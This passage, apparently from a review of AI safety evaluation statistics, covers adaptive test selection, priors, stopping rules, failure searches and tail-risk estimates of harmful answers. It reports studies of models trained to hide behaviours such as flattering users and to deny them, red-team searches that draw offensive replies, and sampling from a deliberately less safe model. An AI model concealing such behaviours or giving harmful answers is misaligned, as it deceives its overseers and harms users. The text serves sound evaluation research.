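To compare these methods with running every prompt equally often, Kher and colleagues stored at least 100 runs of each chat prompt and 20 of each agent task, then simulated up to 1,000 evaluations by drawing from the stored runs. A "pass" meant a refusal on JailbreakBench, a win for one of two models on MT-Bench, and a completed task on the two agent benchmarks. Each evaluation estimated how many prompts had a pass rate above a threshold, which they varied. The last column gives the savings when greedy selection had to match the accuracy equal allocation reached at the end of the budget.

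| Benchmark | Cases | Main threshold | Runs saved by greedy selection | Savings at other thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, web search | 27 | 90% | 43–44% | 40–67% |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 15 | 90% | 43–44% | 20–53% |
| MT-Bench, conversation | 80 | 75% | over 50% | 30–74% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful requests | 100 | 95% | almost none | 54–84% |

At two thresholds on MT-Bench and one on JailbreakBench, greedy selection never matched that accuracy, and the last column leaves these out.

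The savings on agent tasks also depend on what error is measured against. Kher and colleagues used the posterior that the evaluator would hold after seeing every stored run. With ten runs per task, equal allocation had 3.4 times the error of greedy selection on GAIA and 3.0 times on ALFWorld. When they instead measured error against the number of tasks whose observed pass rate was above the threshold, the ratios fell to 1.11 and 1.02. Observed rates from 20 runs are noisy, which explains part of the drop. Still, the evidence that greedy selection approaches the full-data posterior sooner is much stronger than the evidence that it gets closer to the truth.

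JailbreakBench is the closest of the four to a safety test, and the method saved almost nothing on it at the main threshold. The model refused nearly every prompt nearly every time, and it takes many runs to show that a refusal rate is above 95%. With a flat prior, 20 refusals in a row still leave a 34% chance that the true rate is below 95%, and it takes 58 to bring that chance below 5%. Almost every prompt needs that many runs, so choosing which prompt to run next helps little. The large savings came at thresholds of 80% or less, but an evaluator who uses an 80% threshold accepts a prompt that gets a harmful answer in 19% of runs.

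Repeated runs did correct some misleading single results. On ALFWorld, one run of each task produced four failures, but the agent solved two of those four tasks in at least 10 of 15 repeated runs. The posterior gave a 90% probability that even the hardest task had a success rate of at least 3%. If these tasks had been attacks, an evaluator who ran each one once would have wrongly recorded two fairly reliable attacks as ones the agent can't do.

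### When the prior supplies the answer

With few runs per task, the choice of prior can matter more than the data. Kher and colleagues repeated their simulations with five different symmetric priors. With an average of five runs per prompt, changing the prior shifted the average error of greedy selection by 2.6 questions out of 27 on GAIA and by 70 prompts out of 100 on JailbreakBench. Equal allocation was nearly as sensitive to the prior on JailbreakBench, so choosing prompts adaptively is not the main cause of the sensitivity.

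This can be a serious problem when, for example, an evaluator runs 100 tasks four times each and never sees the dangerous behaviour. The table shows the posterior estimates under the flat prior and under Beta(0.5, 0.5), another common default.

| Quantity | Flat prior | Beta(0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average rate | 17% | 10% |
| Expected number of tasks above 50% | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Worst-case rate, median | 63% | 57% |

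These numbers are far too high as estimates of the average. If the average rate over the 100 tasks were above 0.75%, 400 clean runs would happen less than 5% of the time. The estimates stay high because each task has its own independent prior, so clean results on 99 tasks don't lower the estimate for the hundredth. That caution may be reasonable when estimating the worst-case rate.

Independent priors are even less useful when there are fewer runs than tasks, which is common in agent testing. With a budget equal to one run per prompt, greedy selection tried only 67% of the GAIA questions and 26% of the JailbreakBench prompts, so the estimate for each of the others was still the prior.

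### Sharing information between tasks

One remedy is to learn the prior from the results. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fit a single prior, a mixture of up to four Beta distributions, to all tasks. They used five runs per task to predict results over 60 attempts, such as the chance that all 60 succeed. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 1.4 percentage points, compared with 13.7 when they treated each task's observed success rate as its true rate. On much smaller sets of mathematics problems, it was 5 to 7 points instead of 13 to 15. They recommend direct estimates once the number of runs per task reaches the number of attempts being predicted.

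In the example with 400 clean runs, this approach would instead estimate a worst case of zero, because the prior that best fits those results has every rate at exactly zero.

A shared prior describes how the rates are spread out but ignores which tasks resemble each other. A *Gaussian process* adds this. It treats the scores on all tasks as jointly bell-shaped, with higher correlations between more similar tasks. Suppose two tasks both have a prior mean of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and their correlation is $\rho$. If the evaluator learns that the score on one of them is $y$, the prediction for the other becomes

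$$\text{mean} = \mu + \rho\,(y-\mu), \qquad \text{standard deviation} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}.$$

If two tasks each have a prior mean of 30% and a standard deviation of 20 points, with a correlation of 0.8 between them, a score of zero on one lowers the prediction for the other to 6%, with a standard deviation of 12 points, before the other has run. But a small difference in wording can hide a large difference in difficulty. If the second task's true rate is 60%, it is 4.5 standard deviations above the prediction, so the evaluator would consider it practically impossible and have little reason to run the task.

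Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, apply a Gaussian process to whole capabilities. Their system, ACE, used an OpenAI model to divide mathematics into 78 capabilities, such as factoring expressions, and to write roughly 109 problems for each. A text-embedding model then placed the capabilities on a two-dimensional map where related ones are close together. The Gaussian process uses the evaluated model's scores on the capabilities tested so far to predict its score at every point on the map.

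One rule for choosing the next capability to test is to pick the one with the most uncertain score. Another is to pick the one that would most reduce the average uncertainty over all the remaining capabilities. The most uncertain capability is often an isolated one at the edge of the map, so testing it gives little information about the others. In a test on OpenAI's o3-mini that used half of the capabilities for selection and the other half to check the predictions, the second rule reduced the estimated uncertainty faster, but prediction error fell at about the same pace under both rules.

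ACE also depends on the AI model that writes the problems and checks the reference solutions. Afkanpour and colleagues went through 180 of them by hand and agreed with the automatic check on 165. They also found that many problems within a capability were too similar.

A Gaussian process with fixed settings does not use the results so far to choose the next test. The standard deviation in the formula above depends on $\rho$ but not on $y$, so the next choice is the same however surprising the last result was. The evaluator can therefore plan a whole batch of runs in advance. But an unexpected success on a dangerous task won't by itself lead the evaluator to test similar ones, unless the settings are updated or the selection rule takes the predicted score into account.

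The score can also include the cost of a run. *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection* (Anwar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) divides the expected information from a robot trial by a term that grows with the cost of setting up a new task. It also chooses one trial in ten at random, so that early mistakes in the predictions don't permanently exclude a task.

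*BayesAME* uses earlier models' results to judge how similar tasks are. It groups tasks with identical records and assumes that the new model will do about equally well on groups with similar records. If too many tasks share a record, it falls back to random selection, because the new model may perform differently on tasks with the same record. This would usually happen with dangerous-capability pools. If five earlier models each have one pass or fail per task, there are at most 32 different records, far too few to separate hundreds of tasks.

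### When to stop

*BayesAME* stops once the estimate has stayed within a narrow range (0.5 percentage points in the experiments) over a window of recent runs and its 95% *credible interval* is narrower than a limit the evaluator sets. This interval is a range that contains 95% of the posterior probability. Requiring both conditions guards against stopping when the estimate is temporarily stable but still very uncertain.

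Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that the 95% guarantee of an ordinary confidence interval applies to a number of runs fixed in advance and can fail if the evaluator uses the results to decide when to stop. Suppose the model's true success rate is 10% and the evaluator checks the interval after every run from the tenth onwards, planning to stop when it is less than 10 points wide. There is a 35% chance that the first ten runs all fail. The textbook formula then gives an interval of zero width, so the evaluator stops and reports a rate of 0%. If the evaluator had committed to 100 runs, getting no successes would have been almost impossible.

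A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one for each run, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The evaluator can therefore check the results after every run and stop at any point without making the interval invalid.

One way to build a confidence sequence is through imaginary bets. To test whether the average rate could be 50%, the evaluator starts with \$1 and, before each run of a randomly drawn task, bets half of the current money on failure at even odds. If the rate is 50%, those odds are fair, so the money does not grow on average and the chance that it ever reaches \$20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator therefore rules out 50% if the money reaches \$20. Each failure multiplies the money by 1.5, so eight failures in a row turn \$1 into \$25.63 and rule out 50%. The evaluator plays a separate game against every other possible rate, at odds that are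 fair for that rate, and the confidence sequence consists of the rates that have not been ruled out.

This guarantee holds even when the predictions that guide the choice of tasks are wrong, though the intervals then shrink more slowly. Hsu and Shekhar found that uniform sampling sometimes beat their adaptive rules. Very uneven sampling probabilities create large weights, which force the evaluator to bet cautiously.

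### Two kinds of validity

A posterior needs no correction for adaptive selection or early stopping if the statistical model is correct. Once the evaluator knows how a run ended, the reason for choosing it adds no information about the task's rate, provided the choice depended only on results already seen. But if the prior or the assumed similarities are wrong, a 95% credible interval may contain the truth much less than 95% of the time. *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (de Heide and Grünwald, 2017) shows that Bayesian tests can fail to be robust to early stopping when researchers use default priors, as they do in most applications.

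A weighted estimator such as LURE gets its validity from the random draw instead, so a wrong surrogate doesn't bias it.

Relying on a statistical model can make estimates far more accurate when the sample is tiny. In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built a Gaussian process from other models' results and used it to estimate the error rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on nine benchmarks while running 1% of each. Their estimates were off by 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points, compared with 4.0 to 10.8 for random sampling, and were more accurate than LURE's on every benchmark.

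*Finite Population Survey Sampling* (2023) recounts Debabrata Basu's 1971 joke about weighting, in which a circus owner wants to estimate the total weight of 50 elephants by weighing Sambo, who is of average size, and multiplying by 50. The circus statistician insists on a random draw, so they give Sambo a 99% chance of selection and each of the others a 1 in 4,900 chance. They draw Sambo, and inverse-probability weighting puts the weight of the whole herd at 100/99 of Sambo's. If they had drawn Jumbo, the biggest elephant, the estimate would have been 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. The method is unbiased because its estimates average to the true weight over many draws, but each estimate is far from the true weight, and an evaluator who runs one evaluation gets only one estimate.

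The case for random sampling is that nobody can be sure the statistical model is right, especially for a new frontier system. Huang and colleagues prove that their estimator is unbiased, but the proof assumes that the new model and the earlier ones come from the same population. When they deliberately used badly matched earlier models, the error grew by up to 100 times. To reduce this risk, their software groups models that behave alike and gives no estimate if the new model's group has fewer than three members. A model far ahead of its predecessors could easily end up in such a group.

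Government statisticians have had the same argument for decades. *Discussion of "Calibrated Bayes"* (2011) cites a 1983 study by Hansen, Madow and Tepping, who preferred random-sampling methods for reasonably large, well-designed surveys because these methods avoid errors from a wrong model and lose little precision. A model could help most with a small sample, such as an agent evaluation with 50 runs, but that is also where the evaluator has the least data to check the model.

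An evaluator can combine the two approaches by using predictions to fill in the tasks that haven't run and a weighted correction to remove their bias. *CELEUS* (2026) does this. Before draw $t$, let $R$ be the tasks that have already run and $U$ the rest, let $\hat p_j$ be the surrogate's prediction for task $j$, and let $q_t$ be the probability of drawing the task $i_t$ that comes up. Each draw gives the estimate

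$$\hat S_t = \frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{i \in R} y_i + \sum_{j \in U} \hat p_j + \frac{y_{i_t}-\hat p_{i_t}}{q_t}\right).$$

When the surrogate underrates the ten most dangerous tasks in the invented pool, the last term adds the missing 0.8 percentage points on average. *CELEUS* then uses the betting method to build intervals that stay valid no matter when the evaluator stops.

In its experiments, *CELEUS* needed 54% to 62% fewer graded cases than other methods to reach the same precision. However, its selection rules use the new model's answers to every case in the pool, so it reduces grading but not the number of runs. If each run of an agent costs hundreds of dollars, the evaluator would need a rule that chooses tasks before running them. The intervals also widen if the claim extends beyond the pool. With 1,000 cases and half of the 5% error allowance set aside for this, they grow by 4.7 points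 on each side, even if the evaluator grades every case.

An evaluator using a purely Bayesian design can still run a few randomly drawn tasks and compare the results with the posterior's predictions, just as the reserved runs test an item response model.

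## Searching for the most serious failures

A Bayesian design picks the run expected to reduce the evaluator's uncertainty most. An evaluator searching for dangerous behaviour can use the same loop but score each candidate run by how likely it is to reveal a serious failure. As before, *failure* means a failure of safety, such as a model completing a hacking task.

### Probability times consequence

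The usual score for a case is its estimated failure probability times the consequence of a failure:

$$V_i = I_i\,\hat p_i .$$

The evaluator sets the consequence $I_i$ before testing. A task with a 20% failure probability and a consequence of 5 scores 1.0, so the evaluator runs it before a task with a 60% failure probability and a consequence of 1, which scores 0.6.

*Bayesian Optimal Active Search and Surveying* (Garnett, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes active search, which aims to find as many members of a class as possible, from active surveying, which aims to estimate how many there are. The two goals can lead to opposite choices. Suppose one run is left, and the evaluator is 95% sure that a task would reveal a failure. That task is a good choice for a search but a poor one for a survey, because the evaluator already nearly knows the result.

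With more than one run left, the highest score isn't always the best choice. Suppose two runs remain and all failures are equally serious. Task A has a 50% chance of revealing a failure. Tasks B and C depend on the same flaw, so either both reveal a failure or neither does, and the chance that both do is 40%. Running A and then B finds 0.9 failures on average. It is better to start with B. If B reveals a failure, C is certain to reveal another, and if it doesn't, the evaluator can still try A:

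$$0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.1.$$

Garnett and colleagues prove that a search that plans further ahead can beat a more short-sighted one by any factor. But the computation a search needs grows exponentially with the number of steps it plans ahead, so most searches use the simple score and set aside some runs for exploration.

One way to explore is to pick a random case a fixed share of the time, such as one run in ten. Another is Thompson sampling, with each randomly drawn failure rate multiplied by the consequence. Suppose three of four runs of a task have revealed a failure, and the evaluator started with a flat prior. An untried task with the same consequence will get the higher draw a third of the time. With ten untried tasks, the search picks one of them 90% of the time, and with 800 it almost never returns to the task that failed. A flat prior causes this by giving each untried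 task an even chance of revealing a failure. In a large pool, the evaluator needs a more realistic prior, or the search will only run each untried task once.

### A test on 70 airline scenarios

Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026), in *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, tested these ideas on a customer-service agent for an airline. They used 50 scenarios from τ-bench and 20 of their own, and recorded 824 trials, 6 to 17 per scenario. A trial counted as a failure if the agent's actions or the final state of the booking system differed from a reference solution. They then replayed the trials 30 times under each of six policies for choosing the next scenario.

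A fixed rule gave each scenario a consequence score of 5 if the task involved an irreversible action, 4 if it changed a booking and required payment or confirmation, 3 for other changes and 1 for looking up information. The table shows each policy's total of consequence-weighted failures as a share of the total found by an oracle that knew every recorded outcome in advance.

| Policy | 50 trials | 100 trials | 300 trials | 700 trials |
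|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, each scenario in turn | 24.9% | 26.4% | 37.0% | 81.2% |
| Random | 23.9% | 26.3% | 36.5% | 82.4% |
| Highest observed failure rate | 66.5% | 76.0% | 70.4% | 99.9% |
| Failure rate times consequence | 82.1% | 81.3% | 82.5% | 99.9% |
| Thompson sampling times consequence | 81.8% | 77.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |
| The same, with task features | 86.1% | 79.7% | 90.1% | 99.7% |

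The last policy also predicts failure rates for untried scenarios from task features, such as whether the task involves a payment. With 50 trials it reached 86% of the oracle's total, compared with 25% for uniform allocation. A simpler rule that multiplies the observed failure rate by the consequence reached 82%, so most of the gain doesn't require sophisticated statistics. Using task features improved on plain Thompson sampling only up to 100 trials, and plain Thompson sampling clearly beat the simpler rule only at 300 and 500 trials.

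Much of the saving came from avoiding scenarios that never fail. Uniform allocation spent 34% of its first 50 trials on the 24 scenarios of this kind, while the best policy spent under 3%. Weighting by consequence mainly changed which failures the search found. The reported costs imply that the third and fourth policies in the table each found about 42 failures in 50 trials, but their consequences totaled 166 for the third and 205 for the fourth.

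Maji and Ghose Chowdhury also report five times as much discovery per dollar, but they count only the cost of the simulated customer, which was 7 to 10 cents for 50 trials. Including the cost of running the agent could raise or lower that ratio. For hacking tasks, including it might favour the search, since agent runs that solve the task tend to cost less than those that don't.

A search for dangerous capabilities would probably do less well, for several reasons. The agent ran on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and failed more than 40% of the trials, so every policy soon had failures to learn from. In the invented pool of 1,000 hacking tasks, 50 random runs would produce fewer than two. The replay also forced the policies to explore, because each scenario had at most 17 recorded trials, whereas a live search can return to the same scenario indefinitely.

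The ranking also depends heavily on the consequence scores. A lookup scenario that always fails scores 1, so it ranks below an irreversible one that fails a quarter of the time. If the evaluator underestimates the harm from a task, the search may run it only a few times. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined, not verified as safe.

### Repeated failures of the same scenario

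The study's total counts every failed trial, including repeated failures of the same scenario, which makes the comparison with uniform allocation hard to interpret. Uniform allocation takes the 70 scenarios in turn, so its first 50 trials cover 50 different scenarios, and each of its roughly 22 failures comes from a different one. The best policy found about 44 failures, but these could in principle come from as few as three scenarios. A developer who wants a list of things to fix might have been better off with uniform allocation.

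One remedy is to count each further failure of the same kind for less, as in *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022). For example, the first failure in a group of similar tasks could count as 1, the second as 1/2, the third as 1/3 and so on. After the search finds three failures in one group, a task there with an 80% chance of producing another is worth $0.8 \times 1/4 = 0.2$. A task from a new group with a 30% chance of producing a failure is worth 0.3, so the search runs it first. The tasks in each group should share a weakness, and similarly worded tasks may not.

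### Estimating accuracy and finding failures

The best evidence that searching and estimating require different samples comes from *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and Panichella, 2026). Asgari and colleagues took earlier experiments on image classifiers and repeated them on 17 language models that classify code. The models had to detect vulnerabilities, recognise code fragments that do the same thing (clones), or identify maintenance problems. For each model, 13 strategies selected 200 cases for an expert to check. The researchers measured how many of the model's mistakes each strategy found and how well it estimated the model's accuracy.

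The table shows results for six strategies, with errors in percentage points. All except simple random sampling used the model's confidence in its own answer to judge which cases were risky.

| Strategy | Clones, error | Clones, mistakes found | Vulnerabilities, error | Vulnerabilities, mistakes found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KCenterHT | 1.9 | 42 | 3.1 | 76 |
| D²Strat | 2.4 | 42 | 3.2 | 77 |
| Simple random sampling | 2.5 | 41 | 3.4 | 77 |
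| DeepEST | 5.6 | 76 | 8.5 | 95 |
| RHC sampling | 9.1 | 83 | 12.5 | 92 |
| Pivotal sampling | 13.7 | 42 | 28.4 | 60 |

KCenterHT and D²Strat sort the cases into strata by risk and draw at random within each stratum. They gave the best estimates of accuracy but found no more mistakes than simple random sampling. DeepEST and RHC sampling pick risky cases more often and weight the results to correct the estimate. They found the most mistakes, but their estimates were much worse. On vulnerabilities, DeepEST's error was 2.5 times that of simple random sampling, so its 200 cases estimated accuracy about as well as 32 random ones.

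Pivotal sampling did badly at both precision and finding mistakes, so a strategy that gives up precision doesn't necessarily find more mistakes. The best strategy for finding them also varied. On maintenance problems, an adaptive method that usually ranked lower found 126 mistakes when risk was measured by how unusual the input was for the model, while simple random sampling found 80.

No strategy found more than 2.4 times as many mistakes as simple random sampling, and on vulnerabilities the best found only 24% more. These gains are smaller than the 3.5-fold gain in the airline study. The tasks are very different, but part of the gap may be because the airline total could count the same scenario each time it failed.

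Like *CELEUS*, these strategies need the model's output on every case in the pool, because the model's confidence is known only after it answers. They therefore save expert time but don't reduce the number of runs, which makes sense when running 1,000 cases takes only a few minutes.

### What a successful search shows

The share of runs in which a search finds a failure depends on the search as much as on the model. *Query-Efficient Black-Box Red Teaming via Bayesian Optimization* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) fitted a Gaussian process to past results and used it to choose prompts that were likely to draw an offensive reply and differed from earlier finds. With a pool of a million prompts and a limit of 20,000 queries, 10.3% of its queries drew an offensive reply from an early chatbot. Random prompts did so 0.8% of the time, which is an estimate of the pool's average rate. A version that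 could also edit the prompts reached 39%, partly by using prompts that were not in the pool.

Newer systems have the same limitation. In *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026), one AI model writes the tests, and another judges how severe each failure is and how far the harm could spread. Thompson sampling then helps choose the next category of risk to test. Zhang and colleagues state that their results are not estimates of how often failures occur in deployment. They also found that the failures that came up depended on which models wrote and judged the tests. If the search finds fewer failures in one model than in another, that model may be safer, or the search may have been worse at testing it.

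A search can also amplify the judge's mistakes. When the judge marks a harmless answer as dangerous, the search counts it as a success and looks for similar answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an example in which automatic judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as harmful, but rarely made that mistake with other models. A search that relied on those judges to test Claude 2.1 could have used up much of its budget on false alarms.

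An expert should therefore check each important find. One valid success shows that the capability exists, but repeating the case with fresh runs also gives a lower bound on the worst-case rate. If 8 of 10 fresh runs succeed, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the case's success rate, and therefore the pool's worst-case rate, is at least 49%. This holds however the case was found, as long as the calculation leaves out the runs used to select it. An evaluator who retests five candidates and reports the best one needs a stricter bound, such as 99% confidence for each.

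Evaluators who let an AI agent run the search should check that it retests its findings often enough. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave five language models a limited number of noisy measurements to find the best candidates, partly using data on real proteins. Three of the models repeated measurements so often that they tested too few new candidates. Gemini 3.1 Pro repeated too few and often chose a candidate it had measured only once. A final round of checks recovered only about a quarter of the resulting loss, so the paper recommends retesting a leading candidate in every round and the top few at the end.

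### Checking a search against known failures

A search may find nothing because the model is safe or because the search is poor. Kaur's rule for failed attack campaigns requires the probability that a campaign would succeed against an unsafe model. An evaluator can estimate this probability by checking how often the search finds failures already known to exist. Software engineers have done something similar since the 1970s by planting bugs in a program and counting how many the testers find.

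For a capability test, the simplest way to check a search is to replay it on an earlier model with complete results and count how many of that model's dangerous successes it would have found on the same budget. To check a search for harmful behaviour, the evaluator can train the behaviour into a copy of a model and see whether the search finds it. In either case, the people or programs running the search must not know the answers, and the evaluator should not tune the search on the failures used to check it.

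A search's *recall* is the share of known failures that it finds. Suppose a search finds 12 of 20 planted failures, a recall of 60%, along with 3 real ones. If real failures are as easy to find as planted ones, there are about $3/0.6 = 5$ real failures in total, so about two have not been found. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 planted failures, the 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from 36% to 81%. Even if the search finds all 20, the evaluator can only say with 95% confidence that its recall is at least 86%.

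In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of a Llama model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or secretly favouring a country, and taught each one not to admit to it. An AI investigator questioned each version and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With ordinary chat access, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which used another AI model to write many varied openings for that version to continue, raised this to 58.0%.

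Recall depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With the best tool, the investigator succeeded 83% to 87% of the time on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned it from example conversations.

This difference greatly affects how strongly a failed search counts as evidence against a hidden behaviour. Under Kaur's rule, if the evaluator can recognise and discard wrong guesses, a failed search multiplies the odds that the model has a hidden behaviour by one minus the recall. Starting from a probability of 50%, a failed search with a recall of 87% lowers the probability to about 12%, while one with a recall of 31% lowers it only to 41%. The evaluator usually doesn't know which kind of planted behaviour a natural one would resemble, so using the lower recall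 is safer.

Recall also varied with the behaviour. The investigator's overall success rate fell slightly, to 30.9%, when Sheshadri and colleagues gave it transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing tool. But it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, up from 17 with chat access alone, and a hidden concern with animal welfare in 37, down from 60. An evaluator should therefore plant several kinds of failure and report the recall for each, since a search with high average recall can still miss one kind almost every time.

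## Estimating failures too rare to appear in the sample

A search can find failures that a random sample misses, but it doesn't measure how often they will happen in use. If a dangerous response comes up once in a million requests, a test of 1,000 requests will almost certainly miss it, but a service that handles a billion requests a day will produce about 1,000 such responses daily.

A failure can be this rare for two reasons. A model may refuse a particular prompt almost every time but comply once in 10,000 runs, in which case evaluators need a more efficient way to sample responses. Or it may comply readily with a few unusual prompts that hardly anyone sends, in which case they need a way to extrapolate from the prompts in the sample to prompts outside it.

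### Rare responses to a single prompt

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak. They first had each model pick the most likely next word at every step, which gives one fixed response per request. Then they sampled 10,000 random responses to each request and had an AI judge grade them all. The table shows the share of requests that received at least one harmful response.

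| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of responses per request can also change which model looks safer. With few responses, the larger Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen did, but by 1,000 responses it gave harmful answers to more.

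Some of the increase could come from the judge's errors. A judge that wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000 would flag at least one response to 63% of the requests, even for a safe model. The result for Olmo limits how much this can explain, because an error rate above about 2 in 100,000, spread evenly over the requests, would have flagged more than 17.9% of them. The judge may err more often on other models' responses, though, so an expert should read the flagged responses before anyone relies on the larger figures.

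### Sampling from a less safe version of the model

An evaluation that draws 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests needs more than 3 million responses per model. *Importance sampling* reduces this number by drawing responses from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weighting each response to correct for the alteration.

Let $f(x)$ be the probability that the original model gives response $x$, let $g(x)$ be the probability that the altered model does, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if the judge calls the response harmful and 0 otherwise. The elicitation probability of prompt $i$ is

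$$p_i = \sum_x f(x)\,h(x) = \sum_x g(x)\,\frac{f(x)}{g(x)}\,h(x).$$

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's responses, so the evaluator can estimate it from $k$ of them:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\frac{f(x_j)}{g(x_j)}\,h(x_j).$$

This method applies inverse-probability weighting to responses instead of tasks, and it is unbiased as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response the original can.

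Suppose the original model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the altered model gives one once in 10, with every harmful answer 1,000 times as likely under the altered model. Each harmful answer then has a weight of 1/1,000. About 50 of 500 responses from the altered model will be harmful, so the estimate will be about $50 \times 0.001/500$, or 1 in 10,000, with a standard error of about 13% of that value. A sample of 500 responses from the original model would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time, and reaching the same standard error would take about 550,000 responses.

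Real gains are smaller because the weights vary from one response to the next. Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer responses than direct sampling to get matching estimates, and could estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. They also tested two everyday faults, flattering the user and making up facts, and the method helped most when the fault was rarest.

The altered model should be unsafe but otherwise as close to the original as possible. If it gives harmful answers in a style that the original would almost never use, most weights will be close to zero and a few will be enormous. The worst case is an altered model that often gives one kind of harmful answer but almost never gives another. If the second kind accounts for half of the original's harmful answers, most samples will contain none of it. The estimate will then be half the true rate, with no sign of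 the error in the results. Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by blending the altered model with the original and using a trial set of responses to choose the blend whose estimates should vary least.

The smallest estimates have had no independent check. A prompt with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 gives about 10 harmful answers in 10,000 direct samples, which only narrows the rate to between 0.05% and 0.18%. At a true rate of 1 in a million, 10,000 direct samples would contain no harmful answers 99% of the time, and Angell and colleagues left prompts with no harmful answers in the direct samples out of the comparison. They report a rate of 5 in a trillion for one prompt, an estimate that depends entirely on the method.

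The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers rarely have, and the experiments cover only single responses from models that don't reason before answering. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend the method to conversations by multiplying the ratios from every turn. This could be a serious problem for long agent runs, because if each of 20 steps can double or halve the ratio, the final weight can be anything from about a millionth to about a million.

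### From a few runs to a thousand attempts

Singh and Singh (2026) prove in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* that running each task a few times generally isn't enough to extrapolate to a user who tries 1,000 times, no matter how many tasks there are. An evaluator without the weights who takes this approach generally also needs an assumption about how the success rates are distributed.

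Two invented pools of tasks illustrate the problem. In the first, 45.2% of tasks are impossible for the model, and it solves each of the others 20.1% of the time. In the second, it solves each task in one half 1% of the time and each task in the other half 21% of the time. With two runs per task, both pools produce the same shares of tasks with zero, one and two successes, and about 80% of tasks have none. After 1,000 attempts per task, the model will have solved 55% of the first pool and practically all of the second. Two runs per task can't distinguish the pools even with a million tasks, because they can only be used to estimate the averages of $p_i$ and $p_i^2$, which are the same in both pools.

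More runs per task help, but by an unpredictable amount. Singh and Singh used published records with 10,000 runs per task to work out how precisely 16 runs per task would have estimated the share of tasks still unsolved after 1,000 attempts. The estimate was uncertain by a factor of 1.5 in the best of four cases and more than 2,600 in the worst. In one of the cases, 64 runs per task determined the share almost exactly.

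In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) make their forecasts by assuming that success rates follow a Beta distribution, and they devote most runs to the hardest tasks. Their forecasts were much more accurate than those from earlier curve-fitting methods. But Singh and Singh found that on one set of mathematics problems, a forecast of this type underestimated the share of tasks left unsolved by a factor of at least 85. For a dangerous capability, that error would be on the cautious side, because it overstates what the model can do. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that every attempt is independent and has the same success rate, so their method doesn't cover a user who changes the prompt after each refusal.

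### Forecasting the most dangerous prompt

Even a precise estimate of the rate of harmful answers to one prompt is a poor guide to the rate for another. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 plain rewordings of each request. For one request about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated rate of harmful answers from about 1 in 8 million to 28%. A developer therefore needs to know how dangerous the worst prompt users send will be.

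If a share $F(\tau)$ of randomly sampled prompts has a failure rate of at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1-F(\tau)^n$. Angell and colleagues found that this formula worked well when they used 30% of the rewordings to predict the other 70%, although rewordings of the same request were probably in both groups. But if no sampled prompt exceeds $\tau$, then $F(\tau)$ is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, however large $n$ is.

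Jones and colleagues extrapolate instead. Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that one random prompt in $n$ exceeds, which is a natural forecast for the worst of $n$ prompts. Their method first converts each probability to a score,

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p).$$

The score rises with $p$ but stretches small values apart, so one in a million becomes −2.63, one in 10,000 becomes −2.22 and 50% becomes 0.37.

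The next step comes from *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with the highest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of a large number of draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that their scores lead to the *Gumbel* type, for which the highest of $r$ scores exceeds $x$ with probability

$$1-\exp\!\big(-e^{-(x-m)/\beta}\big) \approx e^{-(x-m)/\beta},$$

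where $m$ and $\beta$ are constants and the approximation is good when $x$ is large. Let $S(x)$ be the share of all prompts with a score above $x$. When that share is tiny, the highest of $r$ scores exceeds $x$ with probability of about $r\,S(x)$. Setting the two expressions equal and taking logarithms gives

$$\ln S(x) \approx -\frac{x}{\beta} + \text{constant}.$$

The top of the distribution is therefore a straight line when the evaluator plots the logarithm of $S$ against the score. By definition, $S$ equals $1/n$ at the score of $Q(n)$, so that score increases by $\beta$ each time $\ln n$ increases by 1. In terms of the original probabilities,

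$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-\beta}$$

for some constant $c$. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies $-\ln Q$ by the same factor.

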